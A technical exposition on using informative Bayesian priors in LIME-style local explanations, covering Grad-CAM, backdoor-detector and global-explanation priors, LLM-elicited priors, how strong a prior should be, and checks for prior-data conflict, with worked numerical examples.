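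Grad-CAM needs the network's activations and gradients, which LIME and KernelSHAP don't use, so BayLIME had more information than its black-box competitors. An outside auditor who can only send queries can't use this prior, but a company explaining its own model can. Perturbations are still useful to that company, because in the experiment, combining Grad-CAM with a few hundred perturbation queries gave more faithful explanations than Grad-CAM alone.

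### A backdoor detector as a prior

Prior knowledge about which features matter can also come from a tool that tests the model. NeuralCleanse checks a neural network for backdoors. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that pattern probably approximates an attacker's trigger.

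Zhao and colleagues spread the importance of this pattern over the surrounding pixels with a function that decreases with distance. NeuralCleanse keeps the pattern as small as possible, so without this step real trigger pixels just outside it would have a prior mean of zero. They divided the image into squares of one pixel for one network and two by two pixels for the other, because triggers are often built from such squares. They did the averaging and rescaling in the same way as for Grad-CAM.

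The prior was tested on 500 images containing triggers and on two infected networks that classify German traffic signs. Each network is labelled with the name of the attack used to infect it. Distances to the trigger are given as fractions of the image's diagonal.

| Network | Measure | Prior alone | LIME | BayLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Overlap (higher is better) | 0.000 | 0.385 | 0.406 |
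| BadNet | Distance (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.212 | 0.178 |
| TrojanAttack | Overlap (higher is better) | 0.150 | 0.599 | 0.637 |
| TrojanAttack | Distance (lower is better) | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.049 |

On BadNet, the detector's pattern missed the trigger completely, but using it as a prior still raised the overlap. This is probably because the spread-out heatmap gave some importance to the neighbouring pixels, where the trigger was. A prior that is only roughly right can therefore help, provided its mean is also nonzero at some pixels outside its best guess.

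BayLIME's gains over LIME are modest. Overlap rose by about 5% on BadNet and 6% on TrojanAttack, and the published averages have no error ranges. Distance fell by 16% and 32% respectively, but the NeuralCleanse prior alone had a smaller distance on both networks. NeuralCleanse alone would have been better for an engineer who only needs to know which corner of the image to inspect, and BayLIME for one who needs the exact pixels.

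For this prior, λ is the number of classes, which is 43 for these traffic signs. Zhao and colleagues chose it because the detector compares one candidate pattern per class when it looks for an outlier. But the number of classes is a poor measure of how precisely the detector has located the trigger. On a network with 1,000 classes, the same rule would give the prior 23 times the precision.

NeuralCleanse solves a separate optimisation problem for every class and, like Grad-CAM, needs the network's gradients. However, it only has to run once per network, and its result can then serve as a prior for any image that might contain the trigger.

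### A global explanation as a prior

A prior can also summarise how the model behaves across a whole dataset. This is the approach of Li, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *G-LIME*. (Despite the similar name, the GLIME method of Tan and colleagues changes how LIME samples perturbations and uses no informative prior.) G-LIME first computes a global explanation from a dataset such as the training set. It then fits each local explanation with two penalties, one on the distance from the global explanation and one that removes unimportant features. With g for the global coefficients, an objective of this form is

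Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + a Σⱼ(βⱼ − gⱼ)² + b Σⱼ|βⱼ|

The first two terms are the ridge problem with a prior mean of g and a = λ/α. The third term corresponds to a Laplace prior, a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. Together, the two penalties amount to a prior density proportional to

exp(−½λ Σⱼ(βⱼ − gⱼ)² − ½αb Σⱼ|βⱼ|)

The fit is the most probable set of coefficients under this prior, not the posterior mean. The Laplace part can make coefficients exactly zero, which gives the user a shorter explanation. But the posterior is no longer Gaussian, so P⁻¹ no longer gives the variances.

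With uncorrelated features, the calculation has two steps. The first averages the local estimate with the global coefficient, as before. The second moves the result towards zero by b/2(s + a), where s is the weighted sum of squares of the feature's column, and stops at zero. With s = 50, a = 50 and b = 10, this reduction is 0.05:

| Feature | Global coefficient | Local estimate | After averaging | Final coefficient |
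|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The sparsity penalty shrinks feature C's coefficient as intended. But A and B get the same coefficient, even though only B influences this prediction according to the queries. Feature A matters elsewhere in the dataset, and the prior wrongly makes it look important here too. This is the main risk of a global prior, because local explanations are meant to reveal cases like B.

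To rank features, Li and colleagues use least angle regression, an algorithm that traces how the coefficients change as b varies. When b is very large, every coefficient is zero. As b falls, features enter the model, and the order of entry helps to rank them. In the example, A and B enter together at b = 30 and C enters at b = 8. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on choosing a single b, but it still depends on a, the strength of the global prior.

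Ordinary lasso software, which fits a regression with only the sparsity penalty, can also minimise this objective if we add one artificial row to the data for each feature. The row for feature j has √a in that feature's column, zeros in all other columns (including the intercept's), an output of √a·gⱼ and a weight of 1. The total squared error on these rows equals the second penalty.

Li and colleagues report that G-LIME gave more stable, consistent and accurate explanations than LIME in experiments on real-world tasks. Superpixels in one image have no direct counterparts in another, so the team's InterpretDL library groups them into clusters and computes a global weight for each cluster and class. Each superpixel in a new image then takes its prior mean from the matching cluster.

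The library can compute the global weight by averaging the absolute LIME coefficients. It can also divide each squared coefficient by the sum of the absolute coefficients in its explanation before averaging, which favours superpixels that dominate their explanations. For an explanation with coefficients of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, this division gives 0.18, 0.02 and 0.02.

Both methods discard the sign of the coefficients. If a type of superpixel had a coefficient of −0.20 in every earlier image, its average weight would be +0.20. If that average were used as the prior mean and counted for half of the final estimate, a correct local estimate of −0.20 would become zero. These global weights are a sensible guide to which superpixels matter, but not to whether they count for or against a class. Averaging the signed coefficients would avoid this problem.

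The InterpretDL interpreter also offers less than the published method. It allows only no prior or a "ridge" prior, and has no setting for the sparsity penalty. The default is no prior, so the default settings give ordinary LIME. The strength of the ridge prior is a fixed number (1.0 by default) that doesn't depend on how many earlier explanations contributed to each weight.

Building a global prior takes a lot of computation. InterpretDL's tutorial *LIME Variants part2.ipynb* builds one from explanations of 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with 3,000 samples each. This requires six million queries, or about 12 hours at the roughly 140 queries per second achieved in the tutorial's runs. With the same number of queries, one could raise the sample size of ordinary LIME from 500 to 3,000 on 2,400 photographs, so the prior is only worth building for a large number of explanations.

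Even with six million queries, parts of the prior rest on little data. The developers explain the top five classes for each photograph, which gives 10,000 explanations for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or ten per class on average. The library then divides the superpixels from those ten explanations among the clusters.

The tutorial demonstrates the method on one photograph of a fish, which ResNet-101 labels as a tench with a probability of 0.49. The developers run LIME and then G-LIME five times each, with 500 samples per run, and judge by eye that the G-LIME explanations vary much less. They acknowledge that global explanations are probably less accurate than local ones, so the demonstration is evidence of stability but not of accuracy.

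### Knowledge about the world and knowledge about the model

The prior must describe the model, but human experts mostly know about the world. A credit analyst may be confident that heavy card use adds 0.30 to the risk of default, give or take 0.05. Using 0.05 as the prior standard deviation gives λ = 400 and a prior share of 46% at n = 100. But the model may not have learned the relationship the analyst describes. If its coefficients typically differ from the real ones by 0.20, the two variances add up to 0.0425, λ falls to about 24, and the prior share falls to 5%.

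Even 5% is too much when the explanation is meant to test whether the model agrees with the experts, because then their opinion can't be part of the evidence. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a prior that reflects the model's behaviour from one that makes the explanation look right to people, and they call the second "cheating". Developers can sometimes supply the legitimate kind. For example, a developer who knows that the model never receives the applicant's postcode can set the postcode's coefficient to zero with complete confidence.

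Some researchers have a different goal, which is to adapt explanations to what people know. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021), an overview, proposes using prior knowledge to fit explanations to their users and contexts, narrowing the communication gap between the model and the person. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (2022) adds a user's knowledge to the cost function that selects an explanation. It applies this to counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the prediction.

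The 2022 framework can favour explanations that agree with the user's knowledge, which may increase confidence, or explanations that complement it, which may teach the user something. Both are reasonable ways to choose among explanations that are all true of the model. A prior on LIME's coefficients, however, changes the estimate of what the model does. A bank could safely use an analyst's knowledge to decide which of four coefficients to mention first in a letter, but not to decide how large they are.

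Language models make this kind of knowledge easy to collect. *AutoElicit* (2024) prompts a language model for priors on the coefficients of linear predictive models. It uses 100 different descriptions of the task and combines the responses into a mixture with 100 components. An expert can add information in ordinary language instead of specifying probability distributions.

A mixture has an advantage over a single Gaussian because the queries can change the weight of each component. Suppose two components have means of 0.10 and 0.30 for card use, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and start with equal weight. If the queries give an estimate of 0.28 with a standard error of 0.046, the weight of the first component drops from 50% to 3%. This only works if some component is near the right answer, and a hundred descriptions of one task, given to one language model, may all produce the same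 mistake.

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) examines such priors for Bayesian regression on small samples. The language model is prompted for a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient, with a one-sentence reason for each, and is told that it can't see the data. A second version of the prompt replaces each feature's name with a number and its description with a generic phrase. This control would be worth copying, because if a prior is equally good without the names, its benefit can't come from knowledge of the features. It also shows a limit of such priors for images, since a superpixel has no name that a language model could recognise.

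Both works are about predicting outcomes, so using their priors in LIME requires at least two changes. The prompt has to be about the model's output instead of the real outcome, and the answers need converting to LIME's scale. Suppose a language model predicts that the output will rise by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in card use. For a feature with a Gaussian distribution, the average value in the top quarter is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average of the rest. If the model's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.25, the prior mean for the coefficient on LIME's column of ones and zeros is 0.3 × 0.25 × 1.7, or about 0.13, which is less than half the unconverted value of 0.3.

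A language model was probably trained on a lot of text about credit risk but none about this bank's model, so even after the conversion, its λ needs the same reduction as the analyst's.

### When the prior and the queries share errors

Bayes' rule combines the prior and the queries as though their errors were independent. Suppose both errors have a standard deviation of σ and the two sources get equal weight. If the errors are independent, the combined error has a standard deviation of 0.71σ. If their correlation is 0.8, it is 0.95σ, so the second source adds almost nothing. The posterior formula gives 0.71σ in both cases, so at that correlation the credible interval is about a quarter too narrow.

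Priors built from LIME, whether from similar cases or global explanations, are the most likely to share errors with the present queries, because both can have errors caused by unrealistic perturbations, a badly chosen kernel or a linear surrogate. This is a good reason to prefer sources that work differently, and Zhao and colleagues chose Grad-CAM partly because it uses gradients instead of perturbations. But their prior is not fully independent of LIME, because they average the Grad-CAM heatmap over LIME's superpixels. If one superpixel covers both a dog's ear and the grass behind it, neither the prior nor LIME can score them separately.

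Zhao and colleagues respond to worries about bad priors by arguing that a prior is a piece of evidence, and that it would be unwise to discard evidence without a sound reason. This is fair, but evidence should be weighted by its reliability, which the number of feature maps in a network or classes in a dataset doesn't measure. Their experiments show that priors from Grad-CAM and NeuralCleanse contain useful information, but not whether formulas based on these counts give it the right weight.

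Recent comparisons have not settled the question. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* included BayLIME in its 2026 experiments, but the researchers used the default prior centred on zero to keep the comparison fair and general. One of their datasets, Ames Housing, has 80 features and would have been a good place to try an informative prior. Part of the reason they didn't may be that the available programs make it awkward to set a prior mean. A benchmark that includes "BayLIME" may therefore have tested only the version that behaves like LIME.

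## Choosing the strength of a prior and detecting a bad one

How strong a prior should be depends on how far its mean is from the coefficient that unlimited queries would give, and on how much the least-squares estimate varies between runs. With one feature, a short formula combines these two quantities to give the right strength and the point at which the prior starts to do harm. The formula also explains why Zhao and colleagues saw agreement between runs fall and then rise again as they added queries.

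### When a prior reduces the error

Let β be the coefficient that unlimited queries would give, δ = μ0 − β the error of the prior mean, and v the variance of the least-squares estimate β̂ over repeated runs. The posterior mean is kμ0 + (1 − k)β̂, where k is the prior share, so it misses β by

kδ + (1 − k)(β̂ − β)

The first term is the same in every run, and the second averages zero if β̂ is right on average. Squaring the sum and averaging over runs therefore leaves

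mean squared error = k²δ² + (1 − k)²v

which is the squared bias plus the variance.

In the earlier three-run example, the least-squares estimates were 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, and the prior share was one half. Suppose the true value is 0.25. We use the sample variance of the three estimates, 0.0225, as v.

| Prior mean | Explanations in the three runs | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
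|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 0.30 | 0.20, 0.275, 0.35 | 0.0006 | 0.0056 | 0.006 |
| −0.15 | −0.025, 0.05, 0.125 | 0.040 | 0.0056 | 0.046 |

Both priors halve the spread. The first cuts the error by about three quarters, while the second doubles it and gives the coefficient the wrong sign in one run.

A prior helps if k²δ² + (1 − k)²v is smaller than v, which simplifies to

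δ² < v(2 − k)/k

With k = 0.5 the right-hand side is 3v, or 0.0675, so the break-even error is about 0.26. Any prior mean between −0.01 and 0.51 would reduce the error in this example. This range is wide enough to include zero, though a prior mean of zero only lowers the error from 0.0225 to 0.0213.

Minimising the error over k gives the best share:

k = v/(v + δ²)

The best share of weight for the prior is 0.9 when its mean is 0.30 and 0.12 when its mean is −0.15. At the best share, the error is vδ²/(v + δ²), which is always below v, the error without a prior. Even the bad prior would therefore lower the error slightly, to 0.020, if it got 12% of the weight instead of 50%.

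| Prior share | Break-even prior error | Mean squared error, prior mean 0.30 | Mean squared error, prior mean −0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.006 | 0.046 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.003 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.160 |

The last row shows an explainer that always returns its prior. It beats ordinary LIME whenever the prior's error is smaller than LIME's standard deviation between runs.

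### The best λ does not depend on the number of queries

If the noise model is right, v equals 1/(αwn), and the best share corresponds to

λ = 1/δ²

The number of queries has dropped out. The prior standard deviation should equal the size of the prior's error whether the explainer makes 50 queries or 5,000, and the prior share then falls by itself as n grows. The break-even condition also becomes simpler:

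δ² < v + 2/λ

A prior whose mean is within about 1.4 prior standard deviations of the truth therefore helps at every sample size. With λ = 50, that means an error of up to 0.2. A prior with a larger error helps only when n is small enough. Beyond that point, extra queries reduce the harm but don't make the prior helpful. For example, with a prior mean of −0.15 and n = 1,000, the mean squared error is 0.0030, compared with 0.0020 for the queries alone.

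Nobody knows δ for the input being explained, since knowing it would make the explanation unnecessary. But one can measure its typical size by running many queries on each of a few dozen other inputs, as suggested earlier for Grad-CAM. When that is impossible, a smaller λ is safer, because the error under a prior that is too weak is at most v, the error of ordinary LIME, while the error under one that is too strong approaches δ², which has no such limit.

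Statisticians often express the same caution as an effective sample size, the number of observations a prior is worth. For a dataset of ten observations, Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2017), in *Mixture Data-Dependent Priors*, call a prior worth one observation reasonable and say that a prior worth twenty dominates the inference. In the one-feature case, these are shares of 9% and 67%. Such a limit is useful when nothing is known about δ, but wasteful for a prior that has proved accurate.

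With several features, the formula applies to each independent direction of the coefficients. In the earlier correlated-features example, the prior share was 36% for the sum of card use and debt and 83% for their difference. An error of 0.4 in the prior mean adds a squared bias of 0.02 along the first direction and 0.11 along the second. A bad prior therefore distorts comparisons most when the perturbations rarely separate the features being compared.

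### Why agreement between runs can dip

Zhao and colleagues tested consistency on house prices with 200 runs per explainer. With the full informative prior, the runs agreed more closely at a ratio λ/α of 200 than at 20. With the partial prior, which estimates α from the queries, a smaller λ also gave worse agreement. Both results follow from the formula, because the standard deviation between runs is (1 − k)√v and a larger ratio raises k.

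Agreement did not always improve with more queries. In one of Zhao and colleagues' charts, Kendall's W first fell and then rose as the number of queries, n, increased. They explain this by noting that the prior never changes and a large-sample fit hardly changes, so consistency is lowest somewhere between the two.

Substituting k and v into (1 − k)√v gives a standard deviation between runs proportional to √(wn)/(λ/α + wn), which peaks when wn = λ/α. At this point the prior and the queries have equal shares, and the standard deviation is half the prior standard deviation. For a standardised feature and an average weight of 0.5, the peak would be at n = 40 if λ/α is 20, and at n = 400 if λ/α is 200. The next table uses the settings of the three-run example (λ = 50, α = 1, w = 0.5).

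| n | Prior share | Standard deviation, queries only | Standard deviation with prior | Root mean squared error, prior mean 0.30 | Root mean squared error, prior mean −0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 0.45 | 0.041 | 0.061 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.14 | 0.071 | 0.075 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.015 |

With the bad prior, going from 10 to 100 queries makes the runs agree less but cuts the error by almost half. Anyone choosing n by consistency would stop at 10. With the good prior, the error rises slightly between 10 and 100 queries because λ = 50 is much too low for a prior mean that is off by only 0.05. If λ were 400, which matches the prior mean's error, more queries would always reduce the error.

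Kendall's W depends on ranks, so its lowest point also depends on the gaps between features. Suppose the prior puts debt ahead of card use by 0.05 and the queries put card use ahead by the same amount. When the prior and the queries have equal weight, the average gap is zero and the order changes at random from run to run. A deep dip in W may therefore indicate that the prior and the queries rank the features differently, though a shallow dip is normal even for an excellent prior.

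### Why a prior makes explanations robust to the kernel width

Zhao and colleagues tested 5,000 pairs of kernel widths and found that explainers with partial or full informative priors were clearly less sensitive to the width than LIME. They show the size of the improvement only in box plots.

Let b₁ and b₂ be the least-squares coefficients at two widths, and k₁ and k₂ the prior shares. The explanation then changes by

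(1 − k₁)(b₁ − b₂) + (k₁ − k₂)(μ0 − b₂)

If the prior share is the same at both widths, only the first term remains, and the prior reduces the sensitivity by the factor 1 − k. This is Zhao and colleagues' explanation, and it only requires the prior mean to stay fixed. The second term appears because a wider kernel gives the queries more weight, which lowers the prior share.

Suppose the prior's share is 0.50 at a kernel width of 1.5 and 0.44 at a width of 2.0, roughly what tabular LIME's weights imply for four features if α is fixed. The least-squares coefficient for card use falls from 0.25 to 0.19. With a prior mean of 0.22, the explanation falls from 0.235 to 0.203. With a prior mean of −0.15, it falls only from 0.050 to 0.040, so the wrong prior gets the better robustness score. A wrong prior can also add sensitivity. If the least-squares coefficient were 0.25 at both widths, the same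 prior would still move the explanation from 0.050 to 0.074. A robustness score therefore can't show whether λ is too high.

### Is a prior just another piece of evidence?

Zhao and colleagues answer the worry about "consistently and robustly bad" explanations by treating a prior as evidence that one shouldn't discard without sound reasons. They add that all Bayesian methods depend on good priors, but that because the model's true behaviour is unknown, nobody can tell in practice whether a prior is good.

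The formula supports part of this reply. At the right strength, every prior lowers the error, even one that is off by 0.40. But at a share of one half, that prior doubles the error.

An explainer can test a prior by querying the model more, as often as its owner will pay for. For the loan applicant, 5,000 queries would determine LIME's coefficient to within about 0.007, which is precise enough to measure the prior's error for that applicant. The test shows how far the prior pulls the explanation away from the value LIME would otherwise converge to, but not whether that value describes the model well.

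Zhao and colleagues also accept that one should leave out a prior or new observations if there is proof that they are untrustworthy. Lowering λ is a milder response that needs much weaker grounds, so it can be used when a prior is only doubtful.

### Plotting the explanation against λ

The first check is to recompute the explanation for a wide range of λ and plot the coefficients. This takes no new queries, because only the regression changes. Suppose 100 queries give the loan applicant least-squares coefficients of 0.25 for card use and 0.20 for debt, and the prior means are 0.10 and 0.30.

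| λ | Prior share | Card use | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 8% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 120 | 20% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 46% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 81% | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Card use is the main reason for the refusal until λ reaches about 117, when debt overtakes it. If the bank had chosen λ = 40, it could say that card use remains the main reason unless the prior should have almost three times as much weight. At λ = 400, debt ranks first only because of the prior, and the bank should say so or collect more queries.

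The range has to be wide. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) describes a more local check, which raises either the prior or the likelihood to a power close to 1 and measures how the posterior changes. Raising a Gaussian prior to a power multiplies λ by that power. Raising the likelihood to a power multiplies α instead, which is like adding or removing observations.

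In the one-feature case, the explanation changes by k(1 − k)(μ0 − β̂) per unit of ln λ. This change is small when the prior and the queries agree, and also when the prior has either hardly any or nearly all of the influence. With a prior mean of −0.15 and an estimate of 0.25, doubling λ moves the explanation by 0.067 if the prior's share, k, is one half, but by only 0.002 if it is 99%. An explainer dominated by its prior would therefore easily pass a local sensitivity test. According to the paper, failing to detect sensitivity does not establish that the model is well behaved.

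A related proposal is to report the whole range of explanations instead of picking one λ. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) mentions work that uses a set of priors this way, because the posterior from a single conjugate prior can be insensitive to conflict between the prior and the data. In run 2 of the three-run example, varying λ from 5 to 500 gives a range of 0.255 to 0.295 when the prior mean is 0.30, and −0.11 to 0.21 when it is −0.15. A single Gaussian posterior has the same width in both cases. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Walter and Augustin on imprecision and prior-data conflict, but only as an example of writing the posterior mean as a weighted average.

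### Testing the prior on fresh queries

A plot shows whether the prior matters, but not whether it is right. To check that, one can draw new perturbations, predict the black box's outputs from the prior mean alone, and compare the errors with those of the least-squares fit on the same perturbations. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) describes the general approach of updating a model with one part of the data and comparing its predictions with a held-out part.

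In the loan example, the outputs scatter around the best linear fit with a variance of 0.04. If the prior mean for card use is −0.15 and the true coefficient is 0.25, predictions from the prior have a mean squared error of about 0.07. With 50 fresh queries, the 0.03 difference between these errors is about 2.7 times its standard error, so the test will usually detect it. A prior mean of 0.22 would add only 0.0002 to the error, too little for the test to detect. For a fair comparison, both sets of predictions need an intercept that matches the average output.

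Including the least-squares fit also helps locate the fault. If the prior predicts badly and the fit predicts well, the prior is wrong. If both predict badly, the model probably isn't close to linear in this neighbourhood, and changing λ will not help.

A stricter version checks whether the errors are larger than the prior allows. Slack and colleagues derive the distribution that their surrogate implies for the output at a new perturbation x. It is centred on the surrogate's prediction, and its variance includes both the noise and the uncertainty about the coefficients. With only an informative prior, the prediction is xμ0 and the variance is 1/(αw) + xx′/λ. They use this distribution to decide which perturbations to query, but it would work equally well for this check. However, simply counting how many of 50 outputs fall outside their 95% ranges is unreliable, because all 50 predictions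 contain the same error in μ0.

### Comparing the prior with the estimate

Prior-data conflict occurs when the prior and the query results disagree by more than sampling noise can explain. *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) defines it as the prior having all its mass in the tails of the likelihood. The usual check, which Evans and Moshonov developed in 2006 from earlier work by Box, measures how surprising the estimate would be if the prior were right.

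For one coefficient, the prior implies that β̂ has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ0 and variance 1/λ + v, so the check uses

z = (β̂ − μ0)/√(1/λ + v)

In a single run of the three-run example, an explainer would take v to be 1/(αwn) = 0.02. Since 1/λ is also 0.02, the denominator is 0.2. With a prior mean of −0.15, the three runs give z values of 1.25, 2.0 and 2.75, and p-values of 0.21, 0.046 and 0.006. The check misses the conflict in run 1 because sampling error brings the estimate closer to the prior. Over many runs, it would flag this prior at the 5% level only about half the time, and a prior at the break-even error of 0.26 less than a fifth of the time. Passing the check with 100 queries is therefore weak evidence for the prior.

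More queries make this check more sensitive. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) cites a proof that the p-value converges to the prior probability of values at least as implausible as the true one. That limit is 0.005 for the prior mean of −0.15 and 0.72 for the prior mean of 0.30. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) instead measures how far the posterior moves from the prior. For a single Gaussian coefficient with known noise, this distance grows with the gap between β̂ and μ0, so it gives the same p-value.

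Several coefficients require a joint test. If V is the covariance matrix of the least-squares estimates, the statistic is

(β̂ − μ0)′(I/λ + V)⁻¹(β̂ − μ0)

and, for d features, it should follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Take the earlier example in which card use and debt have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose both estimates exceed their prior means by 0.35. Separately, each has a z of about 1.3, which is unremarkable. Jointly the p-value is 0.02, because the queries determine the sum of the two coefficients well and the sum is far from its prior mean. If one estimate were 0.35 too high and the other 0.35 too low, the joint p-value would be 0.36. Looking at the coefficients one at a time would miss the difference between these cases.

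When there are more features than queries, β̂ is not unique and V does not exist. The test can then compare the outputs with Xμ0 instead. It still can't detect errors in combinations of coefficients that leave every queried output unchanged. For those combinations, the explanation comes entirely from the prior.

The check also depends on a correct noise estimate. *Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014) tests the prior on the noise variance first, then the prior on the means only if the first test finds no conflict. This order also makes sense for explanations, because small proximity weights can make v look far smaller than it is. With λ = 1,000, a prior mean of 0.30 and an estimate of 0.10, z is 1.4 if v is 0.02. If the explainer underestimates v by a factor of ten, z becomes 3.7 and a harmless difference looks like a conflict. The same paper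 notes that a very diffuse prior may avoid conflict and still bias the analysis, so a high p-value doesn't show that a prior is useful.

### Weakening a prior that fails

The simplest response to a conflict is to lower λ. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes preparing a series of progressively weaker priors before seeing the data, then working through them until the conflict disappears. Preparing the series in advance makes it harder to adjust λ until the explanation looks right. The paper adds that sometimes no response is necessary because the data swamp the prior. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) likewise recommends a weaker prior unless the analyst is convinced there are enough data to overwhelm the original.

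If λ is reduced only until the p-value passes 0.05, a bad prior keeps too much influence. In run 2, halving λ from 50 to 25 raises the p-value to 0.10, but the explanation is then 0.12, still less than half the true value. A better method is to set λ from a direct estimate of the prior's squared error. In this run the estimate is (β̂ − μ0)² − v = 0.16 − 0.02 = 0.14, which gives a λ of about 7 and an explanation of 0.20. An estimate from one coefficient is very noisy, so it is better to average over many features or inputs.

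A heavy-tailed prior loses influence when it conflicts with the data. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, explains why a Gaussian prior handles such conflict badly. The tails of the prior and the likelihood both fall so steeply that the posterior settles between their peaks, where both are low. A prior with heavier tails penalises distant values less, so the posterior can move to the values that the data support.

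The best-known heavy-tailed prior is Student's t. In run 2, replacing the Gaussian prior centred at −0.15 with a Student prior of the same scale and four degrees of freedom raises the explanation only from 0.05 to 0.10. The benefit grows as the prior gets worse. With a prior mean of −0.75, the Gaussian gives −0.25 and the Student prior gives about 0.15. The switch does little harm when the prior is good. With a prior mean of 0.30, the explanation in run 1 changes from 0.20 to 0.19. The posterior no longer has an exact formula, but a program can compute it numerically without further queries.

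Gagnon shows that a Student prior never completely rejects conflicting information. Even when the prior mean is far from what the data support, the prior still affects the posterior uncertainty of all the coefficients, although the effect is small when there are many observations. He also examines a prior that matches the Gaussian over its central 95% but has much heavier tails beyond. This prior does discard a mean that is far off, but it still fails when it is badly overconfident, meaning that its mean is only moderately wrong but its scale is tiny. For that case he proposes a density with constant tails. This is relevant to BayLIME because rules that set λ by counting feature maps or similar inputs can easily produce overconfident priors.

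A mixture prior combines an informative component with a weak one, and the weights of the two components change with the query results. Clinical statisticians use such priors to borrow results from earlier trials or other regions. In *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026), the informative component's initial weight is the probability that the new treatment effect is related to the earlier one through the informative model. The next table gives each component half the weight in the three-run example. The weak component has mean zero and standard deviation 0.5.

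| Run | Queries only | Gaussian, mean 0.30 | Mixture, mean 0.30 | Gaussian, mean −0.15 | Mixture, mean −0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.025 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.35 |

With the good prior, the mixture still reduces the range between runs from 0.30 to about 0.20. With the bad one, the explanation moves much closer to the truth in run 2 and slightly closer in run 3, but the range is 0.32, slightly more than without a prior. This disagreement between runs is useful because it exposes a problem that the Gaussian prior would have hidden. Run 1 remains badly wrong because its estimate is so close to the prior mean that the mixture detects little conflict.

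The result depends on the initial weights. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes a rule that gives the weak component the smallest weight at which the conflict test no longer rejects the prior at the 5% level. In run 2, a weight of about 1% would be enough, and the explanation would stay close to 0.05. The rule protects against obvious conflicts but otherwise favours the prior. Egidi and colleagues instead set the weight by the distance between the data and data simulated under the informative prior. In their simulations, this lowered the mean squared error when the prior was wrong. They acknowledge the standard objection that such a prior uses the data twice, and leave regression to future work.

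### Which remedies have a record on explanations

Most of these methods come from general Bayesian statistics. Zhao and colleagues varied λ and α for explanations, but they examined consistency and kernel robustness, which a bad prior improves as much as a good one. Slack and colleagues varied the prior on the noise and measured coverage. There seems to be no published test of conflict checks, Student priors or mixture priors on the coefficients of LIME or KernelSHAP. G-LIME comes closest, because its sparsity penalty corresponds to a distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian. But that distribution is centred on zero, and the pull towards the global explanation is still Gaussian, so a badly wrong global coefficient keeps its full weight.

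Researchers have tested reducing v instead of adding a prior. *S-LIME* (2021) uses a hypothesis test to decide how many perturbations a stable explanation needs, and adds more until it has enough. This avoids the prior's bias but requires more queries. For Shapley values, some estimators use a correction term to remove the bias while keeping part of the reduction in variance.

All the remedies for conflict assume, as Gagnon states explicitly, that the data model is right and the data deserve more trust than the prior. This assumption can fail in local explanation. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compares LIME with explainers that satisfy a constraint LIME's fit violates. On all four benchmarks, these explainers had a lower error with 100 perturbations than LIME had with 100,000, and on two datasets LIME's error was no lower with 100,000 perturbations than with 500. When LIME's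 target is that inaccurate, a prior from a more faithful method would conflict with the queries because it is closer to the truth, and lowering λ would make the explanation worse. Before weakening a prior from a different method, it is therefore worth comparing that method's explanation with LIME's on a measure that doesn't use LIME's regression, such as a deletion curve.

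## Choosing perturbations with the posterior

When the black box is slow, the posterior can help make good use of each query. The width of its credible intervals indicates how many more queries an explanation needs, and its covariance shows which perturbations would narrow those intervals fastest. Slack and colleagues used the posterior for both purposes in BayesLIME. In March 2026, Chugh and colleagues proposed EAGLE (Expected Active Gain for Local Explanations), which uses a different rule for choosing perturbations.

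### How many more queries

BayesLIME first fits the surrogate to S random perturbations, the "seeds". To reach credible intervals of size h, the user then needs about

G = 4s² / [w̄(h/z)²] − S

more perturbations. Here w̄ is the average proximity weight of the seeds, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The misfit s² is the average squared gap between the surrogate and the black box, after multiplying each squared gap by its proximity weight.

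Suppose 100 seeds give a misfit of 0.05 and an average weight of 0.5, and the user wants h = 0.05. The target standard deviation is 0.05/1.96, or 0.0255, which corresponds to a precision of 1,537. A superpixel that is on half the time has a variance of one quarter, so each query adds 0.5/(4 × 0.05) = 2.5 to the precision. The user therefore needs 1,537/2.5, or 615, queries in total, which is about 515 more than the 100 seeds.

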